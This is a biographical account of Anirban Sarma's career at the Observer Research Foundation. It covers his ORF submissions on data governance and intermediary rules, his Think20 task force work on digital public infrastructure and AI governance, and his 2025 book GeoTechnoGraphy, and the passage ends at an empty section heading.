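# Anirban Sarma: career, research and policy work at the Observer Research Foundation

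## Education, early career and first years at ORF, to 2022

Anirban Sarma is an Indian technology policy researcher who directs the Centre for Digital Societies at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank headquartered in New Delhi. ORF's current profile of him lists the programme as the Digital Societies Initiative and his subjects as the digital economy, platform governance, AI, digital public infrastructure and the future of work. His degrees are in English literature and in media and communications, and he worked on community radio, access to information and digital libraries before moving into AI policy.

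Two terms recur throughout Sarma's career. Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared, interoperable digital systems, such as those for identity, payments and data exchange, on which public bodies and private firms build their services. Think20 (T20) is the official engagement group for think tanks at the G20, a forum of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union whose presidency changes each year. Think20 divides its work among task forces of researchers, each of which covers one subject and sends recommendations to the G20 governments. Sarma was a chair of the task force on digital affairs during India's presidency in 2023 and Brazil's in 2024. The recommendations are not binding, but they put detailed technology proposals in front of officials, which is the main reason to care who writes them and from what position.

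### Studies and work before ORF

Sarma earned a master's degree in English literature at Jadavpur University in Kolkata, where he won two gold medals. In 2007 he received an Inlaks Scholarship for a second master's, in media and communications, at the London School of Economics and Political Science. The Inlaks Foundation's record, *Anirban Sarma*, confirms these details. He graduated with distinction in 2008.

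The Observer Research Foundation's older profile, also titled *Anirban Sarma*, gives the fullest account of what came next. It includes a job at Weber Shandwick, a global public affairs agency, where he supported projects for large clients at its Centre of Excellence. The profile gives no dates for this job, and its place in the sequence is uncertain.

Sarma spent much of this period working for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. He designed and managed its initiatives on media development and access to information in Bangladesh, Bhutan, India, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka, according to his World Economic Forum profile. That profile and the older ORF text put his time there at "over eight years", which is compatible with the "nearly a decade" given in the current ORF text and the author biography from Penguin, his publisher. The profiles differ more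 on the nature of the work. The later ones describe him as leading UNESCO's "tech for development" initiatives across South Asia, while the earlier ones mention media development and information and communication technologies. These are probably descriptions of the same job, reworded for readers interested in technology.

Sarma coordinated a World Radio Day event in New Delhi for UNESCO with Ankuran Dutta of the Commonwealth Educational Media Centre for Asia (CEMCA), according to CEMCA's report *World Radio Day observed in New Delhi*. The panel on community radio and social inclusion included an official from India's information and broadcasting ministry, representatives of the Community Radio Association and a media non-profit, and academics. An American community-radio activist gave the opening remarks.

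From UNESCO he went to the National Digital Library of India, an online repository of learning materials, as Chief International Outreach and Communications Officer. The Ministry of Education sponsors the library, and the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kharagpur built and runs it. By April 2025 it offered 125 million digital items. UNESCO had already worked with IIT Kharagpur to host a workshop in Delhi in late 2017. There the library announced plans to work with leading digital libraries abroad, and UNESCO promised to promote resource-sharing among South Asian countries, according to Business Standard's *NDLI to collaborate with international libraries*. The report does not mention Sarma, but his job title describes international work of this kind.

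### ORF, its donors and the foreign ministry

ORF dates from 1990 and calls itself non-partisan and independent. It developed close ties to Reliance Industries from the start. *Readiness and Reliance* (2019), The Caravan's investigation of the think tank, begins with Reliance's founder, Dhirubhai Ambani, who wanted a newspaper after the *Indian Express* ran articles in 1986 accusing the company of manipulating its share price and evading duties. His son-in-law bought a financially troubled Bombay business weekly, which began to appear as the *Observer of Business and Politics* in December 1989. ORF followed soon after, under Ambani's watch, and Reliance has been by far its largest donor over the years, according to The Caravan's *Parent Entity* (2020).

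ORF can accurately be called "Reliance-funded", but more than half of the money it declared for 2022, the year of Sarma's first dated ORF publications, came from other sources. ORF publishes its receipts by quarter. For 2022, its *Domestic contributions received* lists 202.5 million rupees from Reliance, all of it core funding and general grants, which is about 82% of the year's domestic money. Adding the amounts in *Foreign contributions received* brings the declared total to roughly 487 million rupees and Reliance's share down to about 42%. The foreign contributors that year include Britain's foreign office (30.9 million rupees), the US State Department (25 million), the MacArthur Foundation (19 million), Google (13.6 million), Microsoft (13.1 million) and Facebook (11.8 million).

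Some later grants directly concern AI. The MacArthur Foundation's grant record, *Observer Research Foundation*, lists $500,000 over two years from 2024 and $50,000 in 2026 towards a policy brief on AI for inclusion and related activities.

India's Ministry of External Affairs gave ORF 8.4 million rupees in 2022, under 2% of the total and much less than the British foreign office gave. In 2023, when India held the G20 presidency, the ministry gave 39.9 million. The declarations label all of this money "project funding" and do not name the projects.

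Money is the smaller part of ORF's relationship with the foreign ministry. Since 2016 they have jointly run the Raisina Dialogue, a yearly geopolitics conference in New Delhi attended by presidents, prime ministers and generals. The Caravan reported that ORF handles a large share of the cost and organising, while the ministry provides official standing and some funds. S. Jaishankar became foreign minister in May 2019, and his son Dhruva joined ORF that September to direct its new initiative in the United States. Two years earlier, when S. Jaishankar was the ministry's top civil servant and Dhruva worked at the think tank Brookings India, Dhruva had cited his father's absence from Brookings events as proof of a "firewall" between them. Both men spoke at the Raisina Dialogue in January 2020.

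Observers disagree about how much this matters. The German broadcaster's report *Is India stifling liberal think tanks?* (DW) contrasted ORF with the Centre for Policy Research, an older institute that went six months without paying salaries after the government suspended its licence to receive foreign funds. ORF had faced no such pressure. The journalist Jyoti Malhotra told DW that think tanks with government funding tend to echo the government's message. Alok Bansal, a director of the India Foundation, another think tank with links to the ruling party, replied that if ORF is the government's favourite, "it has been every government's favourite", because it has the means and the people to deliver. His reply only partly answers the criticism, since an institute can be useful to every government by not straying far from any of them. But neither the critics nor the accounts establish that a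 donor or a minister steered any particular piece of ORF research. A fairer test is what ORF's researchers told the government when it asked for comments. Sarma helped to write two such replies within weeks of each other.

### The first publications

None of the published profiles gives the date Sarma joined ORF. The earliest dated item in ORF's list of his work, *Anirban Sarma*, is from 27 April 2022, but the list includes only featured pieces, so he may have joined earlier. His first posts were outside the capital's hierarchy. The older profile lists him as deputy director of ORF's Kolkata centre and a senior fellow at its Centre for New Economic Diplomacy. It also mentions the Think20 chair, so it must describe his position in about 2023. The 2022 reports list only the senior fellowship.

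Every listed item from 2022 has several authors, and the first that Sarma signed alone dates from December 2023. The positions below are therefore shared, and those in the two submissions to the government are formally ORF's. The texts do not show which contributions are his and which are his colleagues'.

#### Data governance

The first submission concerned data held by Indian government bodies. In February 2022 the government released a draft policy that would have allowed it to license and sell public data to private companies. After strong criticism, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) replaced it in May with a draft National Data Governance Framework Policy (Purwar, 2022, *Let's Glance Through The Revised National Data Governance Framework Policy*). The new draft proposed an India Data Management Office, which would write the rules for non-personal and anonymised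 data and run a platform where researchers and start-ups could obtain it.

ORF took part in a meeting with the responsible minister of state on 14 June and published its recommendations, written by Shravishtha Ajaykumar, Basu Chandola, Trisha Ray and Sarma, on 29 June. Their main complaint, in Ajaykumar and colleagues (2022), *National Data Governance Framework Policy*, was that the draft gave the new office a long list of powers without specifying who would sit in it. The office would be a division of a not-for-profit company under the ministry, with no basis in statute. They wanted the policy to specify the office's composition and to extend consultations, which the draft limited to ministries, state governments and industry, to civil society and educational institutions.

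On privacy, the four authors distinguished between anonymised data, which has lost every direct or indirect identifier that could lead back to a person, and pseudonymised data, whose identifiers have been replaced with artificial ones and can be restored by anyone with the right additional information. They asked for standards that keep the two apart and that the office would update regularly. They also recommended the UK data protection regulator's "motivated intruder" test, a check of whether someone who set out to identify a person in the dataset would succeed.

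They also asked for published criteria for when the office refuses a request for data, and for a clear statement of who holds the usage rights. The draft gave those rights to the "data principal", which could mean either the owner of the intellectual property or whoever had shared the dataset. They opposed user fees, arguing that charging for access would defeat the purpose of a public platform. These questions are still relevant because AI systems are built using datasets of this kind. According to MeitY's *National Data Governance*, a committee of the government's most senior civil servants approved a national framework for data sharing on 15 May 2026, with the use of AI as a stated aim. It is not known whether any of the framework draws on ORF's advice from four years earlier.

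#### Rules for online intermediaries

The second submission was more critical. In June 2022 MeitY proposed amendments to its 2021 rules for intermediaries, the firms that carry or store other people's data, such as telecom companies, web hosts, search engines and social media. Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act of 2000 gives these firms a "safe harbour", which means they are not liable for what third parties post. ORF replied to the proposal in early July, and Ajaykumar, Chandola and Sarma (2022) summarised the reply in *Draft Amendments to the IT (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021*.

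They first criticised a proposed Grievance Appellate Committee, which would be made up of government appointees and could overrule a platform's decision on a user's complaint. They found the draft unclear about whether the committee would be an executive or a judicial body, and what orders it could make. They argued that such an important forum needed an act of Parliament, and that creating it by ministerial rule appeared to exceed the powers granted by the parent act. If it were created anyway, they said, it should have independent, judicial and technical members. They also predicted that complainants would choose whichever of the committee and the courts seemed more favourable, since the courts would keep their jurisdiction, and that the two would reach contradictory decisions.

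The argument about liability starts from the draft's requirement that an intermediary "ensure compliance" with its own rules and cause its users not to post objectionable material. A firm can only do that by watching what users post and acting as an editor. But section 79 protects intermediaries on the understanding that they merely provide access to a communication system. And in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015) the Supreme Court had relieved them of judging content, holding that the duty to remove something arises from a court order. On this reasoning, the amendment conflicted with both the act it was made under and the court's reading of that act.

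A further clause would have required platforms to respect citizens' constitutional rights. The authors thought this was understandable in spirit but hard to enforce, because fundamental rights in India are enforceable mainly against the state. They also wanted platforms to have more than the proposed 72 hours to handle removal requests, arguing that a blanket deadline pushes platforms to censor first.

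Facebook, Google and Microsoft, all ORF donors that year, stood to gain from a strong safe harbour, but their funding is not needed to explain ORF's conclusion. The Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi raised much the same objections to proactive monitoring and to the design of the appeals committee. Digital-rights groups working in more than ten countries went further than both. Their letter to the ministry, *Comments to the IT Rules 2021 and proposed amendments* (2022), hosted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, urged the government to withdraw the amendments, while ORF asked it to revisit and clarify them. ORF's legal criticism was sharp, but the ministry could grant its request without embarrassment, which perhaps reflects ORF's closeness to government.

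#### Cybersecurity with Europe

Sarma and Chandola wrote the third report of the year, *Enhancing Global Cybersecurity Cooperation* (Callanan, Chandola and colleagues, 2022), with Cormac Callanan, Hannes Ebert and Caitriona Heinl. It was published in October and came out of a closed-door roundtable in New Delhi, held on the sidelines of the Raisina Dialogue and attended by more than 30 European and Indian officials, analysts and company representatives. The roundtable was the first of six planned "track 1.5" meetings, in which officials and outsiders talk together. The European Union and the German and French foreign ministries paid for the work through a project whose aims include winning recognition for the EU as a security provider.

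The paper is most useful on where the EU and India differ. The EU promotes the Budapest Convention, at that time the only binding international treaty on cybercrime, and India has not joined. The paper suggests three likely reasons: the treaty allows access to data across borders, which may seem to infringe sovereignty; India had no part in drafting it; and its legal assistance arrangements have a poor reputation. The EU also backed a permanent UN forum on state behaviour in cyberspace, while India preferred to continue an existing working group and would not commit itself.

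The seven recommendations are milder than this analysis. Several, such as expanding the existing exchanges, exploring the UN proposal and building trust, add little to current efforts. Others are more specific, including named contact points in each government and joint training for third countries, with ransomware in the Indo-Pacific as a priority. The most ambitious is a joint EU–Indian platform to set standards for data sharing, as a "non-aligned" alternative in a market where most platforms come from the United States or China. The paper also calls for global standards to support "open, secure public digital infrastructure", an early appearance of the DPI theme in work that carries Sarma's name. The editing is uneven. The summary dates the roundtable to March, but the introduction dates it to 27 April. The summary also gives the rise in the cost of cybercrime since 2018 as 150% and the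 chapter on current threats gives it as 50%, but the dollar figures quoted in both imply about 67%.

#### Women and technology

The fourth theme was gender, on which Sarma worked in larger teams. His earliest dated ORF publication, *The First Responders: Women Who Led India through the Pandemic*, appeared on 27 April 2022. He wrote it with Pratnashree Basu, Noyontara Gupta, Shruti Jain, Anahita Khanna, Sunaina Kumar, Swati Prabhu, Sitara Srinivas and Shoba Suri, and ORF files it under healthcare, development and gender. *Aspirations, Access & Agency: Women Transforming Lives With Technology*, which he wrote with Vanita Sharma, Suri and Jayashree B, followed on 20 December 2022. The same four wrote *Micro Matters*, a book on using data for development, which appeared in March 2023.

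## Leading Think20 task forces under India and Brazil, 2023–2024

Sarma helped to lead two Think20 task forces. The Indian one in 2023 promoted digital public infrastructure (DPI), while the Brazilian one in 2024 paid more attention to the rights of the people who have to use such systems. Both produced collective statements, and the change in emphasis follows the host governments' priorities so closely that neither statement can be read as Sarma's own programme.

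### What a chair does

Research organisations submit proposals for policy briefs, which are short papers with recommendations to G20 governments. The task force selects the best, condenses their recommendations into a statement and directs it to the G20's Digital Economy Working Group, where officials negotiate. *Inclusive Digital Transformation in the T20*, by Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, describes this process for 2024 and adds that the lead co-chairs put together a calendar of events. The task force received about 200 abstracts that year and chose 98, according to Data Privacy Brazil, the digital-rights organisation that led it with ORF. AI was the most common topic, with 53 submissions.

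Chairs have limited control over themes. In 2024 a committee of three Brazilian institutions fixed the task force's six subjects in advance. T20 Brasil's *Communiqué* (2024) explains that, at the end of the process, the same committee merged the proposals of all six Think20 task forces into ten recommendations, ranked by how many task forces had contributed to each. A specialised idea from one group could easily be overlooked. Sarma had seen a related problem in India, where the task forces' statements had "considerable overlaps". At the opening conference in March 2024, he suggested that chairs meet early in smaller groups to prevent such overlaps.

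### Task Force 2 and digital public infrastructure

The Indian task force's full title was "Our Common Digital Future: Affordable, Accessible and Inclusive Digital Public Infrastructure". Some sources call Sarma its chair and others its co-chair. Global Solutions Initiative's *Our Common Digital Future* names two chairs, Sarma and Sharad Sharma of iSPIRT, a technology think tank in Bengaluru, and lists 18 other people as co-chairs. "Chair" is therefore correct for 2023, though he shared the post. His title in 2024 was lead co-chair. ORF was also the secretariat for Think20 as a whole during the Indian year.

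Twelve of the task force's 21 members came from Indian institutions. They divided their work into four streams: affordable and accessible DPI; digital financial inclusion and social protection; interoperability and standards; and entrepreneurship, skills and jobs. The resulting T20 statement, *Our Common Digital Future*, recommended building DPI through public-private partnerships, provided no single entity controlled it and smaller firms could use it. It also called for open standards, funding without lock-in, and extra support for people who might be excluded because of gender, language, education or disability. It suggested that independent "steward institutions" could oversee the systems as needs changed.

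The statement's main governance proposal is what the members call a "techno-legal" approach. Legislation sets the principles, and technical protocols enforce them while the system is running, so regulators do not have to find and correct breaches afterwards. A data exchange might, for example, refuse any transfer that lacks a record of the person's consent. This works well for rules that a machine can check, but it is less helpful for judging whether someone who needs a food ration or a loan was really free to refuse consent. The members also asked for data protection laws, privacy by design and "checks and balances", but in general terms.

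The statement ended with two requests to governments. The first was for a G20 working group on DPI in the Sherpa track, which the leaders' personal representatives run. The group would draw up common minimum principles, coordinate standards and assess the risks of rapid deployment. The second, the only mention of AI in the statement, was for further work on the subject in the coming year, including how DPI could spread AI applications more evenly around the world.

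The task force also published a sharp critique of digital public infrastructure (DPI), the concept it was promoting. The paper, *Unpacking Digital Public Infrastructure* (Gupta and Nair, 2023), came from Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research organisation whose representative, Urvashi Aneja, was a member of the task force. It sorted the definitions then in use into three kinds. Normative definitions describe what DPI should be, such as inclusive and accountable, or what it should achieve. Inductive definitions generalise from a few favourite examples, usually identity, payments and social registries. The third kind simply combines the meanings of "digital", "public" and "infrastructure". Gupta and Nair found little in these definitions to distinguish DPI from other large digital systems.

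They thought the vagueness hid a conflict of aims. In rich countries, advocates mostly see DPI as a way to limit the power of large technology companies. In poorer countries, they see it as a tool for development and often invite private firms to build and run services on it. India uses both arguments. But a government that relies on private firms without the means to supervise them may end up with the dependence that DPI was supposed to prevent.

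Gupta and Nair also objected that there was more enthusiasm for DPI than evidence to support it. They cited studies of Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, in welfare programmes. On average, biometric authentication by itself had not significantly changed leakage or the value of the goods that households received, but it had raised transaction costs and wrongly excluded more people. They asked the G20 to agree on a definition of DPI, develop suitability tests for use before deployment, fund long-term studies of its effects on citizens, and issue guidelines on public consultation and parliamentary debate. The task force's statement calls for research on social and economic impact but does not propose a test of whether a given sector needs DPI.

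### The case for continuity

In May 2023 ORF and the World Economic Forum started a joint project to help digital policy continue through the yearly change of G20 presidency. It led to the Forum's November white paper, *The G20 Digital Agenda: Cross-Presidency Priorities* (2023). Sarma signed the foreword with Sebastian Buckup, a member of the Forum's executive committee. The paper credits its content to a working group of 24 people, including ORF's president, Samir Saran, and specialists from IBM, Hewlett Packard Labs, the OECD and Tsinghua University. Sarma is not among them, so he is better described as a sponsor of the paper than as its author.

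The argument is simple. Each presidency chooses its own digital priorities, and policy gaps can open at the handover. Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa would hold the presidency in succession from 2022 to 2025, giving emerging economies four years in which to keep access and development on the agenda. The working group proposed five priorities for them to share:

- digital inclusion, access and trust, which underlie the other four;
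- the cybersecurity of emerging technologies, where conflicting national rules raise costs and can make full compliance impossible;
- investment in digital health and sustainability;
- digital infrastructure, meaning both DPI and the movement of data across borders;
- digital skills, including those of regulators.

The paper has no separate chapter on AI. The working group wanted the G20 to endorse security practices for AI, identify "potential governance mechanisms" and promote standards that reduce bias in health and environmental uses. These requests are cautious and include no legal duties for developers. The paper is better on computing power. It notes that much AI software is free, but the industrial capacity to train very large models is not, and a single training run can occupy a huge cluster for months. The working group suggested the proposed US National AI Research Resource as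 a model for giving under-represented researchers access to data and computing.

The paper's weakness is that it recommends continuity without offering a real mechanism for it. The recommendation depends on later presidencies continuing to revisit the same themes, but the G20 has no permanent secretariat to remind them. Brazil's Think20 task force tried to fill this gap a few months later.

### Sarma's essays on DPI and health

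Sarma's own opinion of DPI is clearer in an essay he wrote alone for the Observer Research Foundation's series "What to expect in 2024". The essay is much more enthusiastic than the Digital Futures Lab brief. He described three layers that let people, money and information move through a digital economy: Aadhaar for identity, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI) for instant payments, and the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for sharing data with consent. He wrote that these layers, which together make up India Stack, had "revolutionised public service delivery".

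Most of the essay is about the model's spread abroad. India had signed agreements with eight developing countries to share India Stack for free, and nine countries were building identity systems with its open-source platform, MOSIP. France had agreed to accept UPI. The EU, the United States and Japan had made joint statements with India supporting DPI or cooperation on it. This is good evidence of diplomatic success but weaker evidence of results, since an agreement to cooperate is not yet a working system. Sarma did not discuss the exclusion errors that Gupta and Nair had raised in a brief published by his task force.

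He expected several countries to put the building blocks of DPI in place in 2024 and thought Brazil might share India's enthusiasm, since its instant payment system, Pix, is a near equivalent of UPI. He also predicted more awareness of the link between DPI and AI, arguing that the large volumes of data in DPI could help train AI models, provided that privacy and security were "firmly upheld". He cited India's experiment with "confidential clean rooms", secure computing environments in which a model can train on sensitive data under algorithmic control.

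Sarma wrote about digital health with Varun Kaul, who worked on the subject at PATH, a global health organisation. In *Promoting Digital Health* (Sarma and Kaul, 2023), a brief that Task Force 2 published in June, they looked for partnerships between G20 members. In October they summarised their proposals in the Observer Research Foundation's *How can the G20 build stronger digital health systems?* (2023). They identified four problems: uneven national strategies, weak protection of health data, record systems that cannot exchange information, and poor coordination in a pandemic.

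Sarma and Kaul's first remedy was a common minimum framework for health data. Each country would check whether its data protection law covers the particular needs of such data, amend the law if necessary, review the agencies that control the data, strengthen security and teach those involved why privacy matters. Groups of countries could then share selected data for research, as five Nordic states had done. They also wanted DPI designed for health services, and jointly run centres of excellence to develop and test AI for healthcare.

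The other proposals were a telemedicine task force, a think tank for health emergencies under the World Health Organization, an open repository of digital health policies, and a $150 million fund for start-ups. The pair put the cost of digitising health systems in low- and middle-income countries at $12.5 billion over five years, so the fund would equal little more than 1% of that. The minimum framework seems the most practical of the eight measures, because governments could start by reviewing their own laws. Most of the others require a new institution, which would be hard for a forum without a secretariat to set up.

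### Task Force 5 and data justice

Bruno Bioni, the founder of Data Privacy Brazil, was lead co-chair with Sarma of Brazil's task force, "Inclusive Digital Transformation", and Jaqueline Pigatto of the same organisation was their deputy. The membership grew out of the Global South Alliance, a network of digital-rights groups from developing countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Institutions from richer countries also took part. Sarma, Astha Kapoor of India's Aapti Institute and the Argentine researcher Ramiro Albrieu had all served on the Indian task force.

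Data Privacy Brazil led the drafting of the concept note that guided the year's work. The members agreed to build the note around data justice, the scholar Linnet Taylor's idea of fairness in how data makes people visible, represents them and affects their treatment. A welfare database can be secure and interoperable and still be unfair, for instance if it leaves out people without documents or marks a whole neighbourhood as suspect.

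The final document, T20 Brasil's *Task Force 05 Statement*, differed most from the 2023 statement in its treatment of DPI, which went from being the subject of the whole statement to one recommendation in five. The Indian task force had begun with the promise of DPI and added safeguards. The Brazilian one acknowledged the benefits of technology but said that digital transformation had often "fueled or facilitated discrimination, exclusion and violence". It held that digital services should complement offline ones rather than simply replace them. The two statements also overlapped, since the Indian task force had asked for privacy, inclusion and protection against monopolies.

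That recommendation was for non-binding principles on data justice, interoperability and openness, along with a permanent research fund to assess how G20 policies work in practice. The fund would have partly addressed Gupta and Nair's complaint about missing evidence. To improve connectivity, the members recommended investment in networks and energy supply, subsidised broadband and devices for poor and remote communities, and digital literacy. On disinformation, they wanted regulators to examine platform design and the algorithms that amplify harmful content, not only individual posts, and wanted local moderation teams who know the language and context.

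The task force's most demanding proposal was a global AI accountability framework. It wanted to mandate assessments of the harm high-risk applications could do to people, external audits, and data access for qualified researchers, who could look for problems the assessments and audits had missed. The same recommendation called for investment in publicly accessible computing, decent conditions for the workers who prepare data, and reskilling for women and minorities.

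The proposal needs both audits and computing capacity, because without the computing most developing countries would be left supervising systems built elsewhere, and without the audits they could build their own with no scrutiny. But the statement does not define "high-risk" or specify who would appoint the auditors and act on their findings. The G20 cannot impose such duties itself, so the proposal would depend on national laws, which the framework could at most encourage.

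The task force proposed a new body, Data20, that would bring together members of the G20's engagement groups and officials from its working groups to develop a common approach to data governance, with support from a permanent high-level panel. Kapoor, Bioni and Diepeveen (2024) argued for Data20 in *Call to Action*, published on the Brazilian presidency's website in June. Sarma was not an author. In a separate article, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues compared Data20 to Brazil's Bioeconomy Initiative, which had held inclusive dialogues and ended with a document of guiding principles. Supporters also envisaged a committee that would span at least three presidencies, the kind of mechanism the 2023 white paper lacked.

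The task force also issued a joint declaration with the digital working group of Civil20, the engagement group for civil society (T20 and C20 (2024)). Think20 then signed the São Luís Declaration on AI with Civil20 and the engagement groups for trade unions and women. The business group took part in the negotiations but did not sign. The participants had disagreed over how strongly to support innovation and how much responsibility to place on AI developers, according to Data Privacy Brazil's *Agenda-setting and networked influence in digital policy*, and the four signatories agreed on strong language about regulation.

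### What the G20 adopted

India's G20 presidency achieved the most on digital public infrastructure (DPI). Governments agreed on a G20 Framework for Systems of Digital Public Infrastructure, with a shared definition and principles. India also launched plans for a global DPI repository and proposed the One Future Alliance, a voluntary scheme to help poorer countries with expertise and money. These outcomes appear in the Policy Innovation Lab's *The Evolution of the G20 Digital Agenda* (2026), a comparison of four presidencies led by a group at Stellenbosch University. In the New Delhi declaration, G20 leaders promised responsible, human-centred use of AI for the public good and kept to the G20's 2019 AI principles.

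Much of this agrees with Task Force 2's statement, but the Indian government's own task force on DPI has a better claim to the result. It was led by India's G20 sherpa, Amitabh Kant, and the Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani, who was the founding chairman of the authority that runs Aadhaar. Northeast Herald's *New Delhi releases Report of India's G20 Task Force* credits the group's work for the acceptance of the definition and framework. India later announced a Social Impact Fund for DPI, with an initial $25 million that Brookings' *Brazil's G20 opportunity* called modest. The separate G20 working group that Sarma's task force had requested is not among the outcomes in the Policy Innovation Lab's comparison, and the subject stayed with the Digital Economy Working Group.

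Brazil's G20 took up the task force's themes more readily than its proposals. Pigatto, Karczeski and Paschoalini reported in *G20* that the AI section of the 2024 Rio de Janeiro leaders' declaration calls for fair and participatory governance and protection of rights and dignity at work, and recognises data governance as part of governing AI. The leaders also asked platforms for transparency and accountability. Earlier that year, the G20's digital ministers (G20, 2024) had referred back to India's DPI framework, and the presidency added principles for digital identity that preserve non-digital alternatives. These principles came close to the task force's position that digital services should not simply replace offline ones.

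The firmer requests failed or disappeared. Some officials supported Data20, but government representatives said the G20 lacked the resources for it, such as a permanent secretariat. The Policy Innovation Lab's description of Brazil's agenda, which combines official and Think20 documents, includes mandatory audits and the research fund for DPI, but neither the Lab nor Pigatto and colleagues list them among the leaders' commitments. Data Privacy Brazil later conceded that "policy victories did not come during Brazil's presidency" and said that influencing the leaders' declaration had never been its main measure of success. That standard is convenient in hindsight, since the task force had said in its statement that it hoped G20 members would adopt its recommendations.

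The evidence of influence is better for 2025. South Africa's issue note for the Digital Economy Working Group used the term "data justice" in two of its four priorities, those on DPI and AI. Pigatto and colleagues say their task force had introduced the term to the G20, and a shared phrase this distinctive is less likely to be a coincidence than a shared interest in AI. But they are describing their own work, and the UN's Global Digital Compact, adopted in September 2024, had also put data governance on governments' agendas. An issue note also only sets out topics for discussion and does not commit anyone to a policy.

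South Africa created a task force on AI, data governance and innovation. Its AI for Africa Initiative aims to widen access to computing power, skilled people and representative datasets, which partly matches the 2024 request for publicly accessible computing. The presidency also produced a framework for measuring the public value of DPI, two years after Gupta and Nair asked for better evidence of its effects. Both the initiative and the framework are voluntary.

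## Becoming director, and the two books of 2025

Sarma became director of the Centre for Digital Societies between Brazil's Think20 in 2024, which listed him as a deputy director, and 4 July 2025. The earliest firmly dated use of his new title is in the author notes to a volume on digital public infrastructure that the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) published that day. Penguin's page for the book he published in March 2025 also calls him director, which would put the move a few months earlier, but the note is undated and publishers revise such notes. The centre was probably new when he took charge, because ORF's *Annual Report 2024* does not include it among the organisation's research programmes.

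ORF has probably since renamed the centre the Digital Societies Initiative. Its staff in 2025 included Basu Chandola, who had worked with Sarma on the 2022 submissions to the government, and a research assistant, Tanusha Tyagi. Sarma does not run all of ORF's technology research. Anulekha Nandi, who also wrote for the July volume, belonged to a separate Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology.

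### The argument of *GeoTechnoGraphy*

Sarma wrote *GeoTechnoGraphy* with Samir Saran, who is his superior as president of ORF. Penguin published it under its Viking imprint in March 2025. Sarma and Saran do not divide the book between them, so its views are shared. Two reviews give the fullest accounts of its argument: *Power and Territory in the Digital Age*, from the Brazilian foreign-policy institute CEBRI, and Doszpodné Polgár's *Navigating the Nexus* (2026), from a Hungarian journal.

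The title stands for "a coalition between geography, technology, and society". Saran and Sarma begin by rejecting the idea that the internet has made location irrelevant, pointing out that people still fight fiercely over land. One of their opening cases, which Penguin published as an excerpt titled *The New Power Map*, is Donald Trump's victory in the 2016 US presidential election. Trump had over 19 million followers on Twitter, 18 million on Facebook and almost 5 million on Instagram. This allowed what marketers call big-seed marketing, in which a message goes to many people at once instead of to a few influencers who pass it on. But Saran and Sarma think his understanding of voters mattered more than his reach. He talked to people in declining industrial states about their own jobs, towns and land, and they ask whether he would have won without linking "people to place". The excerpt does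 not compare his campaign with his opponent's, so the case illustrates their thesis without testing it.

The historical chapter explains how power became linked to territory, covering Magna Carta and the Peace of Westphalia, the 1648 treaties from which the authors trace the principle that each state is sovereign within its own borders. Datta (2025), in *Cold comfort in the rise of digital technology*, noted that this history is mainly European. The authors also discuss decolonisation, but Europe is still an odd foundation for a book in which they object to the Global North writing the rules of the digital world.

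The book's main concept is the "cloud society", a virtual community whose members live in particular places but use the internet to find like-minded people, exchange views and act politically. Worldwide protests over Israel's attacks on Palestinians are one example, since they turned a dispute over territory into a cause for people with no connection to the land. The book argues that such ties are weaker than those formed face to face, but strong enough to put pressure on governments. It also warns of a "new tribalism", in which platforms sort users by preference into groups that are each convinced of their own version of events.

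Uzair Qadri's review for the newspaper Kashmir Reader, *An 'Unputdownable' Guide to Digital Power*, praised almost everything about the book except its "Huntingtonian lens". Samuel Huntington, an American political scientist, argued in the 1990s that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between civilisations, defined largely by culture and religion. Qadri considers Huntington's original essay "largely propagandistic" and fears that loyalty to like-minded groups across borders could end in ethnic violence. His fear is reasonable, but his objection is partly misplaced, because Saran and Sarma think borders still matter and they too treat tribalism as a threat. Cloud societies also fit Huntington's theory badly, because a protest over Gaza can bring together people from every civilisation on his list.

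### Who controls the channels

Cloud societies depend on platforms that belong to a few companies. Saran and Sarma attribute this concentration to data. The more people use a platform, the more its owner learns about them and the better it can tune its algorithms, and users find it increasingly hard to leave. In one chapter title, they ask whether Big Tech is "the new clergy", because technology firms now guide people's beliefs and choices much as religious authorities once did.

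The companies also derive power from how people present themselves online. Users build idealised versions of themselves, which the authors call the "mediated self", and increasingly deal with the world through them. This reveals what they want, fear and resent. A campaign with access to this information can target those emotions as well as deliver a message. The book's examples are Trump's victory and Jair Bolsonaro's in Brazil in 2018. The worst case in the book is Myanmar, where genocidal propaganda against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, spread quickly through social networks.

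In an extract they adapted for the World Economic Forum, *2 experts on the 'design flaws' in today's era* (2025), Saran and Sarma trace much of this trouble to four flaws in how the digital world developed. Platforms shaped by the US Constitution's strong free-speech protections carry American assumptions about speech into countries that set tighter limits on it. Private companies provide services that citizens depend on, but often ignore the laws of the countries where they operate. Innovation is concentrated in the United States and regulation in Europe, so developing countries have little say in either. And some countries adopt new services before their institutions know how to supervise them.

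The evidence for the divide between innovation and regulation is good. US institutions produced 61 significant AI models in 2023, compared with 21 from the European Union and 15 from China, while the EU wrote the first comprehensive AI law. The authors conclude that principles presented as "universal" or "responsible" come from a small part of the Global North.

Their examples of corporate defiance are less convincing. They complain that WhatsApp threatened to leave India in 2024 if the government kept demanding that it break end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. But encryption protects the privacy they want to defend, and here WhatsApp was protecting it from the state. They also criticise Twitter for refusing Indian requests to remove content. Three years earlier, Sarma and his ORF colleagues had warned the Indian government that tight deadlines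 for such requests push platforms to censor first. The two positions are compatible, but the book's extract gives much less weight to the risk of government overreach.

Nigeria is a similar case. Its government suspended Twitter for seven months from June 2021, after Twitter deleted a post by the country's president. Saran and Sarma present the suspension as the dilemma of a state with little capacity to regulate, but retaliation is at least as plausible a motive.

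The companies criticised in the extract are American. Reliance, ORF's largest donor, owns Jio, one of India's biggest telecom companies, and Reliance's chairman, Mukesh Ambani, endorsed *GeoTechnography*. Nandan Nilekani, Aadhaar's first chairman, also endorsed it, according to Bhattacharji Rose. The endorsements do not show that either man influenced the text, but they raise the question of whether the book's objection to concentrated private power extends to Indian conglomerates.

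### What the authors want states to do

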